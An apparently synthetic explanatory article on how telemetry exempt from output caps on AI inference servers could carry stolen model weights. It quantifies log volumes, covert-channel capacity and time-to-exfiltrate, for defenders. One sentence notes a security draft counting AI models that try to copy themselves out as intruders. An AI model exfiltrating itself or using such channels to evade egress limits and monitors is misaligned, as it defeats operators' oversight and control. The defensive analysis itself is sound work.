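# Logs, metrics and traces as exceptions to output limits on AI inference servers

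## Output caps and the telemetry that serving hosts send

An output cap limits how many bytes may leave the serving hosts, the machines that run an AI model for users, in a given time. Operators use it to protect the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to any input. The serving hosts hold the weights in memory. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring and without having paid for the training.

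Besides the model's replies, serving hosts send out telemetry, which is data about their own operation, including logs, metrics, traces and records of requests. Engineers need it to run a large service, and its volume often exceeds that of the generated text. If an operator caps the replies but doesn't count the telemetry, a thief who controls a host can send stolen data out as telemetry.

### Size, rate and time

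A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte per parameter and 2 TB at two. Developers of commercial models rarely publish parameter counts. A reader who commented on Rinberg's *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) estimated that the weights of Grok-3 and Grok-4 take up 1.5 to 3 TB, based on Elon Musk's statement that the models have 3 trillion parameters.

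On an ordinary data-centre link, files of that size are no great burden. A connection of 10 gigabits per second moves 1 TB in about 13 minutes. Size starts to help the defender only once somebody limits the rate. The time a theft takes is then

T = S / R

where S is the size of the weights after any compression the thief applies, and R is the rate available to the thief. Suppose, as Rinberg does, that a single wire leads out of the machine and passes 100 gigabytes (GB) a day. An intruder with full control of the machine still gets only 100 GB a day, so a 1 TB model takes ten days. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, worked a more generous case for the defender: 2 TB of weights and 1 GB a day of unfiltered traffic, which comes to 2,000 days.

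Compression can make S much smaller. Lossless methods help little; Cloudflare's *Unweight*, a tool for running models faster, makes weights 15 to 22% smaller. But a thief can accept some loss and repair the model afterwards with further training, which an operator serving live traffic cannot do. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated that attackers could shrink weights 16-fold to 100-fold this way, which would cut Karvonen's 2,000 days to 125 or 20. The 16-fold figure comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. They suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The evidence for this is weaker because it is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, though they also found signs that larger models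 compress better. An operator who bases a cap on the file size on disk is probably setting it too high.

R needs the same suspicion. Brown and colleagues use a fuller version of the formula:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the original size of the model, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data sent to each user per day, N is the number of user accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can hold hidden data. The denominator breaks R into factors for a thief who takes data out through the model's replies, so it has no term for telemetry. Suppose an operator caps replies at 100 GB a day while the same hosts send 400 GB a day of exempt logs. The upper bound on R is then 500 GB a day, and the minimum time to steal the 1 TB model falls from ten days to two. A real thief could not fill every byte of those logs with stolen data, so the bound overstates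 the danger by an amount that depends on what the logs contain.

### From a proposal to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt set out the case for caps in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are far larger than most secrets that defenders protect, such as emails or source code, so Greenblatt argued that a limit on total uploads might hold even against an attacker who had completely taken over the serving hosts. He gave about a 25% chance that the method could fairly cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about 60% that compressing replies and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees. He also said the ideas were not especially original.

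Greenblatt acknowledged in passing that the upload cable would have to carry some traffic besides the model's replies, such as ssh, the protocol engineers use to log in to remote machines. He expected such traffic could be "tiny in aggregate". That is plausible for remote logins, but a large fleet's telemetry will stay that small only if someone limits it.

Anthropic adopted a form of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outbound traffic, on the environments where weights reside. Most of the other security measures, of which there were more than 100, followed established practice. Anthropic called the bandwidth controls more experimental in its full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It expected to reach, over time, limits low enough to make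 it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that the first limits were looser. It also reported that the work had the side benefit of forcing it to find out how data was flowing out of its internal systems. Such an inventory would probably include telemetry, but Anthropic's description of the controls gives no byte figures and does not mention how logs count against the limits.

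*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is the most demanding version so far. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a 2024 RAND report's term for protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state agencies. The draft places every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated zone inside a network that has no outside connections. The operator limits outgoing bytes at the edge of that zone.

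The cap appears in the draft's guidance on SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", a control from the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit on outbound bandwidth, enforced by hardware. Each organization sets the limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft also calls for monitoring, but the cap still limits outbound transfers if monitoring misses an attempt or otherwise fails. A web copy from the SL5 Task Force (2026), the non-profit behind the draft, was updated on June 4, 2026 and is still version 0.1.

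The guidance assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and calls for alternative controls where they are not. Whether the assumption holds depends on the period over which outputs are counted. Rinberg estimates, very roughly, that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. At that rate, the model is much larger than an hour's text, but a year's text is 365 times larger than the model. A busy public service therefore strains the assumption even before logs are counted, and the operator also has to leave headroom for peak hours. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory that uses its models internally to automate its research, where far less text may need to leave. Telemetry matters in both cases. The guidance on SC-7(10) does not name it, but logs that engineers must read outside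 the enclave are required outputs, unless the operator moves the systems that use them inside.

### What a cap contributes at different speeds of theft

The significance of a ten-day theft depends on what the defender can do in that time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) sorts thefts on this basis. Some finish before anyone can intervene, as when 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Some last days or weeks, which gives an incident-response team time to notice and act. Others take months or years, by which time the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

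A cap prevents the near-instant theft, provided that it covers all the hosts together. If each of 10,000 hosts had its own allowance of 100 GB a day, the fleet could send 1 TB in under a minute and a half. The operator has to count outgoing data at a shared boundary or set the separate allowances so that they add up to a safe total.

When a theft takes days or weeks, the cap only delays it, so defenders have to detect the theft before it finishes. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance p of catching the thief on any day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With p at 1%, a ten-day theft succeeds about 90% of the time and a 200-day theft about 13%. The model shows why a cap achieves little when monitoring is weak, although a fixed daily chance is a crude assumption, since a thief who sends less each day is presumably harder to notice.

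A cap alone will seldom make the theft of a model take years, because it has to be high enough to let customers' traffic through. To slow a theft that much, the defender also has to reduce the share of the permitted bytes that a thief can use. Rinberg and colleagues do this for replies by re-running a random sample of requests on a trusted server and comparing the results. On one 30-billion-parameter model, they cut the usable share below 0.5%. They calculate that for a 1 TB model at a service with about 1 TB of daily traffic, this extends the theft from about one day to more than 200 days. They assume that the serving host connects to the outside only through the API server that passes on requests and replies, so their result doesn't cover logs that leave by another route.

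Output caps also don't protect small secrets. They work for weights because weights are large, but an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes long. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that operators can monitor and slow the flow of replies but cannot shut it off, and that leaks too slow to carry off the weights could still carry small secrets.

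### The four kinds of telemetry

The table gives an invented record of each kind, all from the same host at about the same moment.

| Kind | What it is | Example record |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A time-stamped record of an event, as free text or as named fields | `2026-12-05T10:14:07Z WARN host=srv-0412 queue above limit, 212 waiting` |
| Metric | A number measured repeatedly | `10:14:00 host=srv-0412 gpu=3 temperature_c=71` |
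| Trace | The course of one request through the system; each timed step in it is a span | `trace=9c41 span=generate_reply start=10:14:07.220 duration_ms=184` |
| Request record | A stored copy or summary of a prompt, the reply and their metadata | `request=58213 model=v7 seed=40961 prompt="How long is the lease?" reply="Two years."` |

Metrics are the most rigid of these, with the same few fields and new numbers every few seconds. Logs can hold any text a programmer thought useful. Request records contain the users' text and the model's, at any length. In Rinberg and colleagues' scheme, each record holds the input, the output, references to the exact model release and code version, and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during generation. The scheme's verification depends on these records, so a defender cannot simply switch them off to save bytes.

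### One request's telemetry, and who can falsify it

Suppose a user asks how long a lease runs. The API server gives the question an identifier and passes it to a serving host. The inference process on that host, which holds the weights and generates text, queues the request, reads the prompt and writes the reply. It records when each step starts and ends, and these timings become spans. It also adds one to a count of requests served and, if the queue is too long, writes a log line. Either this process or the API server writes the request record.

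A second program on the same host, the agent, gathers the telemetry that the inference process produces. It adds readings from the machine itself, such as GPU temperature, and sends everything in batches to a collector. The collector, usually on another machine, receives telemetry from many hosts and may filter or thin it before passing it to the telemetry store, a searchable database. The store's readers are security analysts, billing systems, automatic alerts, engineers watching dashboards and sometimes an outside company that runs the store. The data crosses the boundary somewhere between the agent and the last reader, depending on where the operator has put the collector and the store.

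This section assumes an intruder who controls all the software on the serving host, including the inference process, the agent and the operating system. Rinberg and colleagues likewise treat the inference server as fully corrupted. Brown and colleagues give their attacker the compromised server and the unencrypted weights, but no physical access. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that try to copy themselves out as possible intruders.

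Any record from the host may be false, including the GPU temperature, the queue length and the agent's own count of the bytes it has sent. An operator therefore has to count and filter telemetry on equipment that the intruder does not control, such as a network device at the boundary or a collector on a separate machine. Rinberg and colleagues apply the same rule to request records. In their design, the API server writes these records to a tamper-evident log.

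This assumption is harsher than the ones some operators have planned for. The measures Anthropic described in 2025 left nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope, whereas Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. But the assumption covers only the host. An intruder who also took over the device that counts the bytes could lift the cap, which is a good reason to enforce the cap in hardware.

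## How many bytes logs, metrics, traces and request records add

An operator needs to know how much telemetry the hosts send before counting it against an output cap. Few AI companies have published volumes, and most public numbers come from talks and customer stories about log storage. These volumes reach petabytes a day (a petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 TB).

### Company-wide totals

OpenAI processes over 9 PB of logs a day, according to *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study from CNCF, the foundation behind much of the open-source software involved. Virtualization Review's *KubeCon CloudNativeCon North America 2025 Day 2* (2025), which reports on a November 2025 keynote based on the case study, gives 10 PB. At 9 PB a day, OpenAI processes 1 TB of logs about every ten seconds. Rinberg roughly estimated that OpenAI generated 1 TB of text a day.

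Each machine at OpenAI runs several agents, including Fluent Bit, the OpenTelemetry Collector and Datadog's agent. Because of fast growth, some workloads were sending the same logs to two different stores, which uses twice as much of an output cap as sending them once.

Log volume can also grow quickly. In June 2025 ClickHouse (2025), whose database holds OpenAI's logs, reported growth of more than 20% a month, or about ninefold a year if compounded. The 9 PB figure is a year old, so today's is probably higher unless OpenAI has started discarding more. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, log volume rose 50% overnight. An operator who had based a telemetry allowance on the previous month's average would have started losing logs on launch day, when engineers most needed them.

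Character.AI, a much smaller company that runs chatbot characters, has a larger published total. ClickHouse's *Scaling observability at Character.AI* (2025) gives 300 trillion log lines, or 450 PB, a month before sampling. That is 15 PB a day and 1.5 kB a line. OpenAI's 9 PB may be lower because it was measured after sampling, but CNCF does not state whether it was.

The Character.AI figures are not fully consistent. ClickHouse gives 450 PB once as Character.AI's total and once as the output of the company's "backbone" services, which write about 60% of the logs. Character.AI handles thousands of queries a second. Even at 10,000 queries a second, 300 trillion lines a month would mean more than 11,000 lines per query, so either the backbone services log an extraordinary amount or the total is too high.

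The storage figures are also inconsistent. After sampling, the company keeps about 50 billion lines a month. At 1.5 kB each, three to four months of lines come to 225 to 300 TB, which should compress to 11 to 20 TB at the 15-fold to 20-fold compression ClickHouse reports. But ClickHouse reports over 150 TB of compressed logs, which would require the kept lines to average more than 10 kB. The raw total is therefore a rough estimate, accurate to perhaps a factor of ten.

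### From a company to a host

These totals cover whole companies. OpenAI's logs come from its research clusters and enterprise service as well as ChatGPT, and Character.AI's come partly from mobile and web apps. A large website can log as much without serving a model. eBay produces 15 PB of logs a day from 4,600 microservices, the small programs that together make up its site, according to CNCF's *KubeCon CloudNativeCon Europe 2025 day one keynote recap* (2025). Log volume depends heavily on how many programs a company runs and how much their programmers chose to log, so nobody can work out the serving hosts' share from a company total.

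Dividing Character.AI's total by its roughly 4,000 servers gives a crude average of 3.75 TB of raw logs per server per day. Much less crosses the network, because an agent on each server samples the logs before sending them. If the 50 billion lines left after sampling are also 1.5 kB each, they come to about 0.6 GB per server per day. An intruder who controls a server can turn off its sampling, so the 0.6 GB estimate applies only to uncompromised servers.

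The best measurements that can be traced to individual machines come from supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Shin, Osborne and colleagues report in *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics* that the whole centre produces 4.2 to 4.5 TB of operational data a day. The storage system accounts for about 3.3 TB of this, and power and temperature readings from the compute nodes account for 537 GB. The centre's newer machine, Frontier, has 9,408 nodes according to *HPDR* (2025), a paper on compressing scientific data. Dividing the 537 GB by that count gives about 57 MB of readings per node per day.

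Logs add less than that or not much more, depending on which logs one counts. Shin and colleagues give 8.64 GB a day for system logs and events, or under 1 MB per node. *STREAM*, an earlier paper on the same centre by Adamson, Osborne and colleagues, lists a separate log from Frontier's cluster-management software at 3.68 MiB a second, or about 35 MB per node per day.

So a Frontier node, with four GPU modules, sends roughly 100 MB a day. A serving host has similar hardware, so its hardware metrics may well be similar in size, and the Oak Ridge figures are a fair guide to them. The figures are a poor guide to data that grows with traffic, because a supercomputer runs a modest number of long jobs, while a serving host answers many short requests and can write logs, spans and a copy of the text for each one.

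### What sets the volume

For logs, traces and request records, the bytes per second are

B = q × n × b

where q is the number of requests per second, n is the number of records each request produces and b is the average size of a record. (Logs that no request triggers, such as those written when a program restarts, need a term of their own, usually a small one.) For metrics the formula is

B = m × b / i

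where m is the number of series, b is the size of one reading and i is the number of seconds between readings. A series is one measured quantity with one set of labels, for example the temperature of GPU 3 on a given host. Traffic does not appear in the second formula, so an idle host sends as many metric bytes as a busy one.

Programmers control n, often without thinking about it. A developer who adds one log line inside a loop that runs once per generated token has added 500 lines to a 500-token reply. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, about four bytes each in English.)

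The size of a record, b, varies about sevenfold among the published log figures, from roughly 200 bytes at ClickHouse to 1.5 kB at Character.AI. Adamson and colleagues' message counts at Oak Ridge work out to about 400 to 450 bytes per log message. ClickHouse monitors its own cloud service, and the totals in *Scaling our Observability platform beyond 100 Petabytes* (Crispin and McDiarmid, 2025) work out to about 870 bytes for each record that arrives through OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, and about 217 bytes for each row copied directly from the database's internal tables. By the time of a later talk, *Reliable OpenTelemetry at Scale* (Li and Seliverstov), the same system had grown to more than 200 PB and a quadrillion events, or roughly 200 bytes per event.

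Much of a typical record is context. Crispin and McDiarmid show an example with 14 fields and about 330 characters, where the new information is that some data was copied in five milliseconds. Most of the other fields identify the machine, its address and region, the source table and the time window. CNCF describes how OpenAI also adds details of the machine and workload to every log line. Engineers want these fields because they make each record searchable on its own, so the host sends them again with every record.

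For metrics, m can grow very quickly. If a team labels a measurement with several fields, every combination of values that occurs becomes its own series. A single latency measurement split by 25 request types, 20 result codes and 20 ranges of duration can produce 10,000 series. Crispin and McDiarmid avoid conventional metrics for some data because their service has tens of thousands of machine names, and labeling by machine name would multiply the number of series again.

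Even so, metrics tend to be small next to logs. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Observability* mentions "billions of time series metrics". At 16 bytes per series every 15 seconds, each billion series would produce about 92 TB a day, or 1% of the company's logs.

### Why request records outgrow replies

The prompt in a request record is usually longer than the reply. A user may paste in a contract and ask for a one-line answer. The application also adds its own instructions to the prompt, and often documents it has looked up.

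Agents, meaning here AI models that work through a task in many steps (not the telemetry programs of the same name), make the imbalance much worse. At each step the model reads the task, everything it has done so far and the results of every tool it has used, and then writes a short instruction for the next step. If the first prompt has a tokens and each of n steps adds g more, the prompts together contain

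n × a + g × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Take an assumed task of 50 steps that starts from 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, of which the model writes 200. The prompts add up to 1,325,000 tokens, or 5.3 MB, and the model's own output to 10,000 tokens, or 40 kB. Full request records for this task would be more than 130 times as large as the replies. Nearly all of that is repetition, and a system that stored each new piece of text once would need about 0.2 MB.

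Each step also produces its own spans and log lines. In the opinion piece *Your AI agents are generating data you can’t afford to monitor*, Mann (2026) argues that agents are driving growth in telemetry that could overwhelm companies' budgets and infrastructure.

The largest published figure for request records is Anthropic's. According to ZenML's *Petabyte-Scale Data Infrastructure for Constitutional AI with Purpose-Built Security and Retention* (2026), a second-hand summary of a talk, the system where Anthropic stores prompts and replies holds roughly 170 to 200 PB in tens of billions of rows and takes in gigabytes of new data per second. Even 2 GB a second is about 170 TB a day. The conference listing for the talk, Google Cloud's *Scaling intelligence*, confirms that Anthropic built an auditing system for prompts and replies but gives no volumes.

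If both totals are right, the average row takes up at least 1.7 MB after compression. That is too much for text alone, since 1.7 MB of text is over 400,000 tokens even before compression. Images and uploaded documents probably account for much of the size. According to ZenML, the system has to split large items into 4 MB chunks because of images, documents and longer contexts. The total may also include extra copies. The request records of a service that accepts files can therefore be far larger than an estimate based on its text traffic.

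### Compression on the wire

Telemetry programs commonly collect records into batches and compress each batch before sending it. Compression greatly reduces the size because the same field names, host names and phrases recur across records. On Summit, Oak Ridge's older supercomputer, sensors produce 460,000 readings a second, and the compressed stream comes to about 1 MB a second, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). That is about 2 bytes a reading, or some 19 MB per node per day. Messages can also leave out the field names if sender and receiver share a stored list of the fields, as Adamson and colleagues describe. By their counts, Frontier's sensor messages average about 105 bytes.

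Published compression ratios often describe data in storage rather than in transit. Character.AI's 15-fold to 20-fold average comes from a database that groups all values of one field together before compressing them. A batch in transit mixes fields and covers only a few seconds, so it will probably shrink less. Anthropic's system compresses each prompt and reply before encrypting it, because encrypted data looks random and would hardly shrink.

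The device at the boundary counts bytes as they pass, so honest telemetry that compresses tenfold needs only a tenth of the allowance. An operator gains from this only by lowering the allowance to match. Model weights shrink little without loss, and a thief who finds an allowance sized for uncompressed logs can fill all of it with compressed weights. (The same difference gives defenders a way to look for hidden data.)

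### A worked example

No public source breaks down the telemetry of a single serving host, so this example uses an invented one. It generates 5,000 tokens a second and serves 10 requests a second, so the average reply is 500 tokens, or 2 kB. All sizes are before compression.

| Traffic | Assumption | GB per day |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 5,000 tokens/s at 4 bytes | 1.7 |
| Prompt records | 40 kB per request | 35 |
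| Logs | 20 lines of 1.5 kB per request | 26 |
| Traces | 30 spans of 500 bytes per request | 13 |
| Metrics | 10,000 series, 16 bytes every 15 s | 0.9 |
| All telemetry | | 74 |

The telemetry is about 43 times the size of the text. A thief who kept it at its usual volume would need at least 13 days to send 1 TB of weights from this host, even if they could replace every byte of telemetry with stolen data. With 1,000 such hosts, each sending a different thousandth of the weights, the minimum would be about 20 minutes.

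The 40 kB prompt is about 10,000 tokens, which is long for a chat but short for an agent. The log line size is Character.AI's average. The span size is a guess, consistent with the size of log messages at Oak Ridge. Each metric reading takes 16 bytes, 8 for the time and 8 for the value. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Telemetry, GB per day | Multiple of the text | Days for 1 TB, one host |
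|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 43 | 13 |
| Prompts of 400 kB (an agent with a 100,000-token context) | 385 | 223 | 2.6 |
| Prompts of 2 kB (short chats) | 42 | 24 | 24 |
| 200 log lines per request | 308 | 178 | 3.3 |
| Log lines of 217 bytes | 52 | 30 | 19 |
| 1 request/s with 5,000-token replies | 8.3 | 4.8 | 121 |
| Metrics every second | 87 | 50 | 11 |

Of the assumptions an operator is likely to get wrong, prompt length matters most, because it varies widely between customers and has been rising with the use of agents. Attachments also make prompt records larger. If one request in 25 includes a 1 MB image, the average record doubles in size. If the API server writes the request records, none of these bytes need to leave the serving host, and the host's telemetry falls from 74 to 40 GB a day.

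The number of log lines per request is the next largest unknown. Twenty is modest for a service that logs every stage of its work, and far below the 11,000 implied by Character.AI's total. The line count is also the easiest unknown to change by accident, because a single setting can turn on detailed debugging logs across the fleet.

The ratio of telemetry to text depends strongly on how many requests make up the 5,000 tokens a second. A host produces logs, spans and prompt records for each request, so one writing a few long reports sends far less of this data than one classifying thousands of short messages. An operator therefore cannot estimate telemetry from the token rate alone, and a ratio measured on one product is not a reliable estimate for another.

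Metrics add little to the total in either table, but only because the readings are compact and infrequent. With Frontier's 105 bytes a message and one reading a second, the same 10,000 series would produce 91 GB a day, more than all the other telemetry combined.

Compression would lower the figures in every row. At an assumed ratio of 10 to 1, the original host sends 7.4 GB a day. If the operator cuts the allowance to that level, sending 1 TB takes about 134 days. But 1,000 hosts with that allowance could send 1 TB in a little over three hours, so the number of hosts matters more than any other assumption in the example.

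## How much hidden data a telemetry stream could carry

A thief could hide less than 74 GB a day in the telemetry of a serving host that sends 74 GB a day, because most telemetry is repetitive and a false value in many of its fields would contradict something the operator already knows. An operator can estimate how much data could be hidden by using methods from covert-channel analysis, which US government and academic researchers developed for military computers from the 1970s on.

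### Covert-channel analysis

A covert channel is a path through which a program passes information in violation of the system's security policy. Such paths survive even when a system controls access to every file, because a computer also reveals information in other ways, such as through the error messages it returns when it refuses access (Millen, 1987).

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense required developers seeking its higher security ratings to search for covert channels and determine the maximum bandwidth of each. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains how to do both. The US catalogue of security controls still includes these two steps, as *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*.

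Some of the Center's rules for measuring bandwidth carry over to telemetry. Other programs on the same machine can cut a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, but the reduction depends on how busy the machine is, so developers had to assume that nothing disturbs the channel. Where several channels can run at once, the Center advised adding up their bandwidths. For an AI service, that means adding up the bandwidths of all its hosts.

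The limits carry over less well. The Defense Department's guidelines treated channels under 0.1 bits a second as harmless and asked developers to reduce the others to 1 bit a second where they could. The Center thought channels above 100 bits a second did not belong in a secure system, because old computer terminals ran at about that speed. At 100 bits a second, sending out 1 TB of weights would take more than 2,500 years.

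The Center conceded that no specific policy justified these numbers, and argued that the right limit depends on what the system protects. For an archive of 10,000 satellite images, a channel of 10,000 bits a second leaks about 18 images an hour, which the Center considered negligible. But a channel of only 0.1 bits a second leaks a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. For a key that stays in use for eight hours, the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits a second. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, likewise argued that capacity alone does not measure the danger, and proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside it. They also suspected that many practical high-security systems can never eliminate covert channels.

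Weights are much more like the satellite archive than the key. An operator who wants the theft of 1 TB to take at least a year can tolerate a leak of about 250,000 bits a second across the whole fleet, or 2.7 GB a day.

Whether telemetry is a covert channel depends on the definition. Butler Lampson, who introduced the idea in 1973, called a channel covert if nobody designed or intended it to carry information, which excludes telemetry. The Defense Department's definition depends on whether the transfer violates policy, so it includes stolen data in a log line. The Center added that studying covert channels is of little use where programs can already release secrets through permitted ones. Similarly, a careful estimate of hidden capacity is of little use to an operator whose hosts may send unlimited free text in exempt logs.

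### Hidden capacity

The hidden capacity of a telemetry stream is the most data per second that a compromised host could place in it without breaking the format rules. It is

C = r × h

where r is the number of records per second and h is the number of bits in each record that a verifier outside the host cannot predict or check. The verifier can be a collector on a separate machine, for example. If it would accept any of N values in a field, that field adds at most log₂ N bits to h. A field with only one acceptable value adds nothing, and a field with 1,024 adds ten bits. Where a host sends several kinds of record, the operator works out C for each kind and adds the results.

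Rinberg and colleagues apply this reasoning to a model's replies by counting the tokens their verifier would accept at each position. Because the count does not depend on guessing what an attacker will do, the bound covers methods nobody has thought of yet. It is also pessimistic, since it assumes the attacker makes perfect use of every acceptable token.

The formula covers only what the records contain. Their number, order and timing can also carry information, which is why SC-31 covers timing channels as well as storage channels. Rinberg and colleagues assume there is no timing channel. The estimates below exclude this extra capacity, much of which a collector can remove by sorting records and forwarding them on a fixed schedule.

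### Four classes of field

How much a field adds to h depends on what the verifier knows about it.

| Class | Examples | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Host name, region, model version | None, if the verifier has an inventory to compare them with |
| Derivable from other fields | A duration, when the record also gives the start and end times | None, if the verifier recomputes it |
| Checkable against an outside source | The text of a prompt, which the API server also has; the time of an event | log₂ of the number of values within the tolerance |
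| Uncheckable | Random identifiers, free text in error messages, readings that only the host can take | log₂ of all the values the format allows |

The same field can fall into different classes at different companies. For example, a duration that nobody recomputes is uncheckable in practice, even if recomputing it would be easy. Much of a typical log line is context that a verifier with a good inventory can check, leaving only a few characters that could carry hidden data.

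Tracing software commonly records timestamps to the nanosecond. If the collector can confirm only the second in which an event happened, it has to accept any of a billion values, and this tolerance lets each timestamp carry about 30 bits of hidden data.

A monitor has to tolerate normal variation in output, so more variation leaves more room to hide data. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues re-ran replies that contained no hidden data on a trusted server, small numerical differences between runs changed at least one token in 41% to 87% of the replies, depending on the model. Their monitor detected a simulated leak of 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B but missed one of 0.030 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose tokens differed from the re-run three times as often when nothing was hidden. Telemetry probably behaves similarly, in which case an operator who makes legitimate records more regular also makes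 them easier to check.

The amount of hidden data an uncheckable field can carry depends on its cardinality, the number of distinct values it can take. Google applies this idea in Encrypted Zone, a system for running programs that its operator cannot see into. In the documentation, Google treats a compromised program's telemetry as a possible covert channel and identifies fields with high, unbounded cardinality as the risk. In the current developer preview, programs' ordinary text output still bypasses Encrypted Zone's filter. Google calls this a temporary security gap.

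### The bound for trace identifiers

A random identifier is especially hard to check, because an honest host is supposed to make it unpredictable. No test of a single value can show that the host chose it dishonestly.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a widely used web standard, gives each trace an identifier of 16 bytes and each span one of 8 bytes. W3C recommends random trace identifiers, partly because they reveal nothing about the user or the system. The invented host serves 10 requests a second, and each request produces one trace with 30 spans. If the host chooses all the identifiers, they can carry at most

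10 × 16 + 300 × 8 = 2,560 bytes per second

or 221 MB a day. That is about 0.3% of the host's telemetry. But 1,000 such hosts could send 221 GB a day, which is enough to move 1 TB in about 4.5 days. If the thief first shrinks the weights 16-fold, the low end of what Brown and colleagues thought feasible, it takes under seven hours.

The next table gives the same kind of bound for other parts of the host's telemetry. It leaves out prompt records because the API server can write or check them.

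| What the verifier cannot check | MB per day, one host | Time for 1 TB, 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and span identifiers, each counted once | 221 | 4.5 days |
| Span identifiers only | 207 | 4.8 days |
| Identifiers, including every repeat | 829 | 1.2 days |
| Start and end times of spans, 30 bits each | 194 | 5.1 days |
| Metric values, all 8 bytes | 461 | 2.2 days |
| Metric values, if only 1,000 are plausible for each series | 72 | 14 days |
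| Log text, all of it | 25,900 | 56 minutes |

Log text is by far the largest entry, so it makes sense to trim it first. Deleting every log line would slow the theft a great deal, but it would not close the channel. The identifiers, times and full metric values would still come to 876 MB a day per host, so 1,000 hosts could send 1 TB in a little over a day.

Span identifiers account for nearly all of the identifier bound, so making trace identifiers predictable lowers it only slightly. In many systems the API server creates the trace identifier and the host only passes it on, so the verifier knows what it should be, which removes 14 MB a day from the bound. W3C's *Trace Context Level 3*, a draft of a later version, asks for randomness only in the last 7 bytes of the trace identifier. Even if a verifier could predict the other 9 bytes, the bound would fall only from 221 to 213 MB a day.

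Repeated identifiers affect the bound more. Each span record normally contains identifiers for the trace, the span itself and the span that started it, which total 32 bytes. A verifier can treat the repeated values as derivable only if it compares the records with one another. Otherwise, the bound is almost four times as high.

The W3C format also has an optional companion field for text in a format each tracing company chooses, and services should pass on at least 512 characters of it. If span records include this field and the host can write to it, 512 characters per span add 13 GB a day. An operator should count the field as free text, even though it travels with the identifiers.

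A service can make its identifiers checkable by generating them from the current time with a reversible function. The receiver can then undo the function and confirm that the time is about right. W3C suggests this method in its standard to protect users' privacy and leaves the details to each service. The seeds that fix a model's random choices pose the same problem, because anyone who can choose a supposedly random number can use it to send information. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require the seeds to come from a trusted generator that the intruder cannot influence. An operator could similarly have a machine outside the host reissue the trace and span identifiers.

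### The objection that logs are an easier route

When Rinberg and colleagues presented their method for checking replies, a reader objected in the online discussion that a thief would do better to use the logs. The reader argued that a few terabytes of logs is unremarkable, and that someone who can get code onto the inference servers can probably also read their logs. One of the researchers agreed that logs were worth considering as a route. The team had concentrated on replies because they are the one kind of traffic that an operator cannot cap. The researcher added that a hardened site would want to aggressively cut both the volume of its logs and their entropy (unpredictability, the quantity that h limits), but did not know how large the minimum necessary logs would be compared with the replies.

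The example host generates 1.7 GB of text a day. If checking limits the share usable for hidden data to 0.5%, the replies can carry 8.6 MB of hidden data a day. If the service does nothing about its telemetry, the unchecked identifiers in it can carry about 26 times as much.

The 0.5% depends on what the operator does with the verifier's findings, which Rinberg and colleagues left to each security team. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. It raised false alarms in nearly every run of 250 honest replies, yet missed an attacker who did not know the seed. Their own method caught that attacker after a median of 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. The leaks it missed were slow, and at 0.030 bits per token, 1,000 hosts would need about 600 days to send 1 TB.

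A thief would also pay nothing to extract data through telemetry, because the operator covers the cost of sending and storing it. The reader calculated that extracting 1 TB through replies would cost $1.4 million at $25 per million tokens, even if every token carried as much data as it theoretically could. That calculation seems to treat a terabyte as one trillion bits rather than eight trillion, so the figure should be about $11 million. The 200-fold slowdown from checking would raise this to $2.3 billion, and the reader suggested that training a rival model might then be cheaper.

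Nobody seems to have published an answer to the researcher's question about the minimum necessary logs, but the formula gives a target. For the theft of 1 TB to take a year when 1,000 hosts each serve 10 requests a second, the operator can allow about 25 uncheckable bits per request, with nothing left over for metrics. A single random span identifier has 64 bits, so the operator would have to change how the service makes identifiers, however few records it keeps.

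Telemetry also conflicts in practice with the checking scheme of Rinberg and colleagues, which lets a message leave the data centre only if it responds to a recorded input. A GPU temperature reading is not a response to a prompt, so an operator who adopts the scheme has to block such readings or make an exception for them, and that exception needs its own bound.

### What a thief needs at the other end

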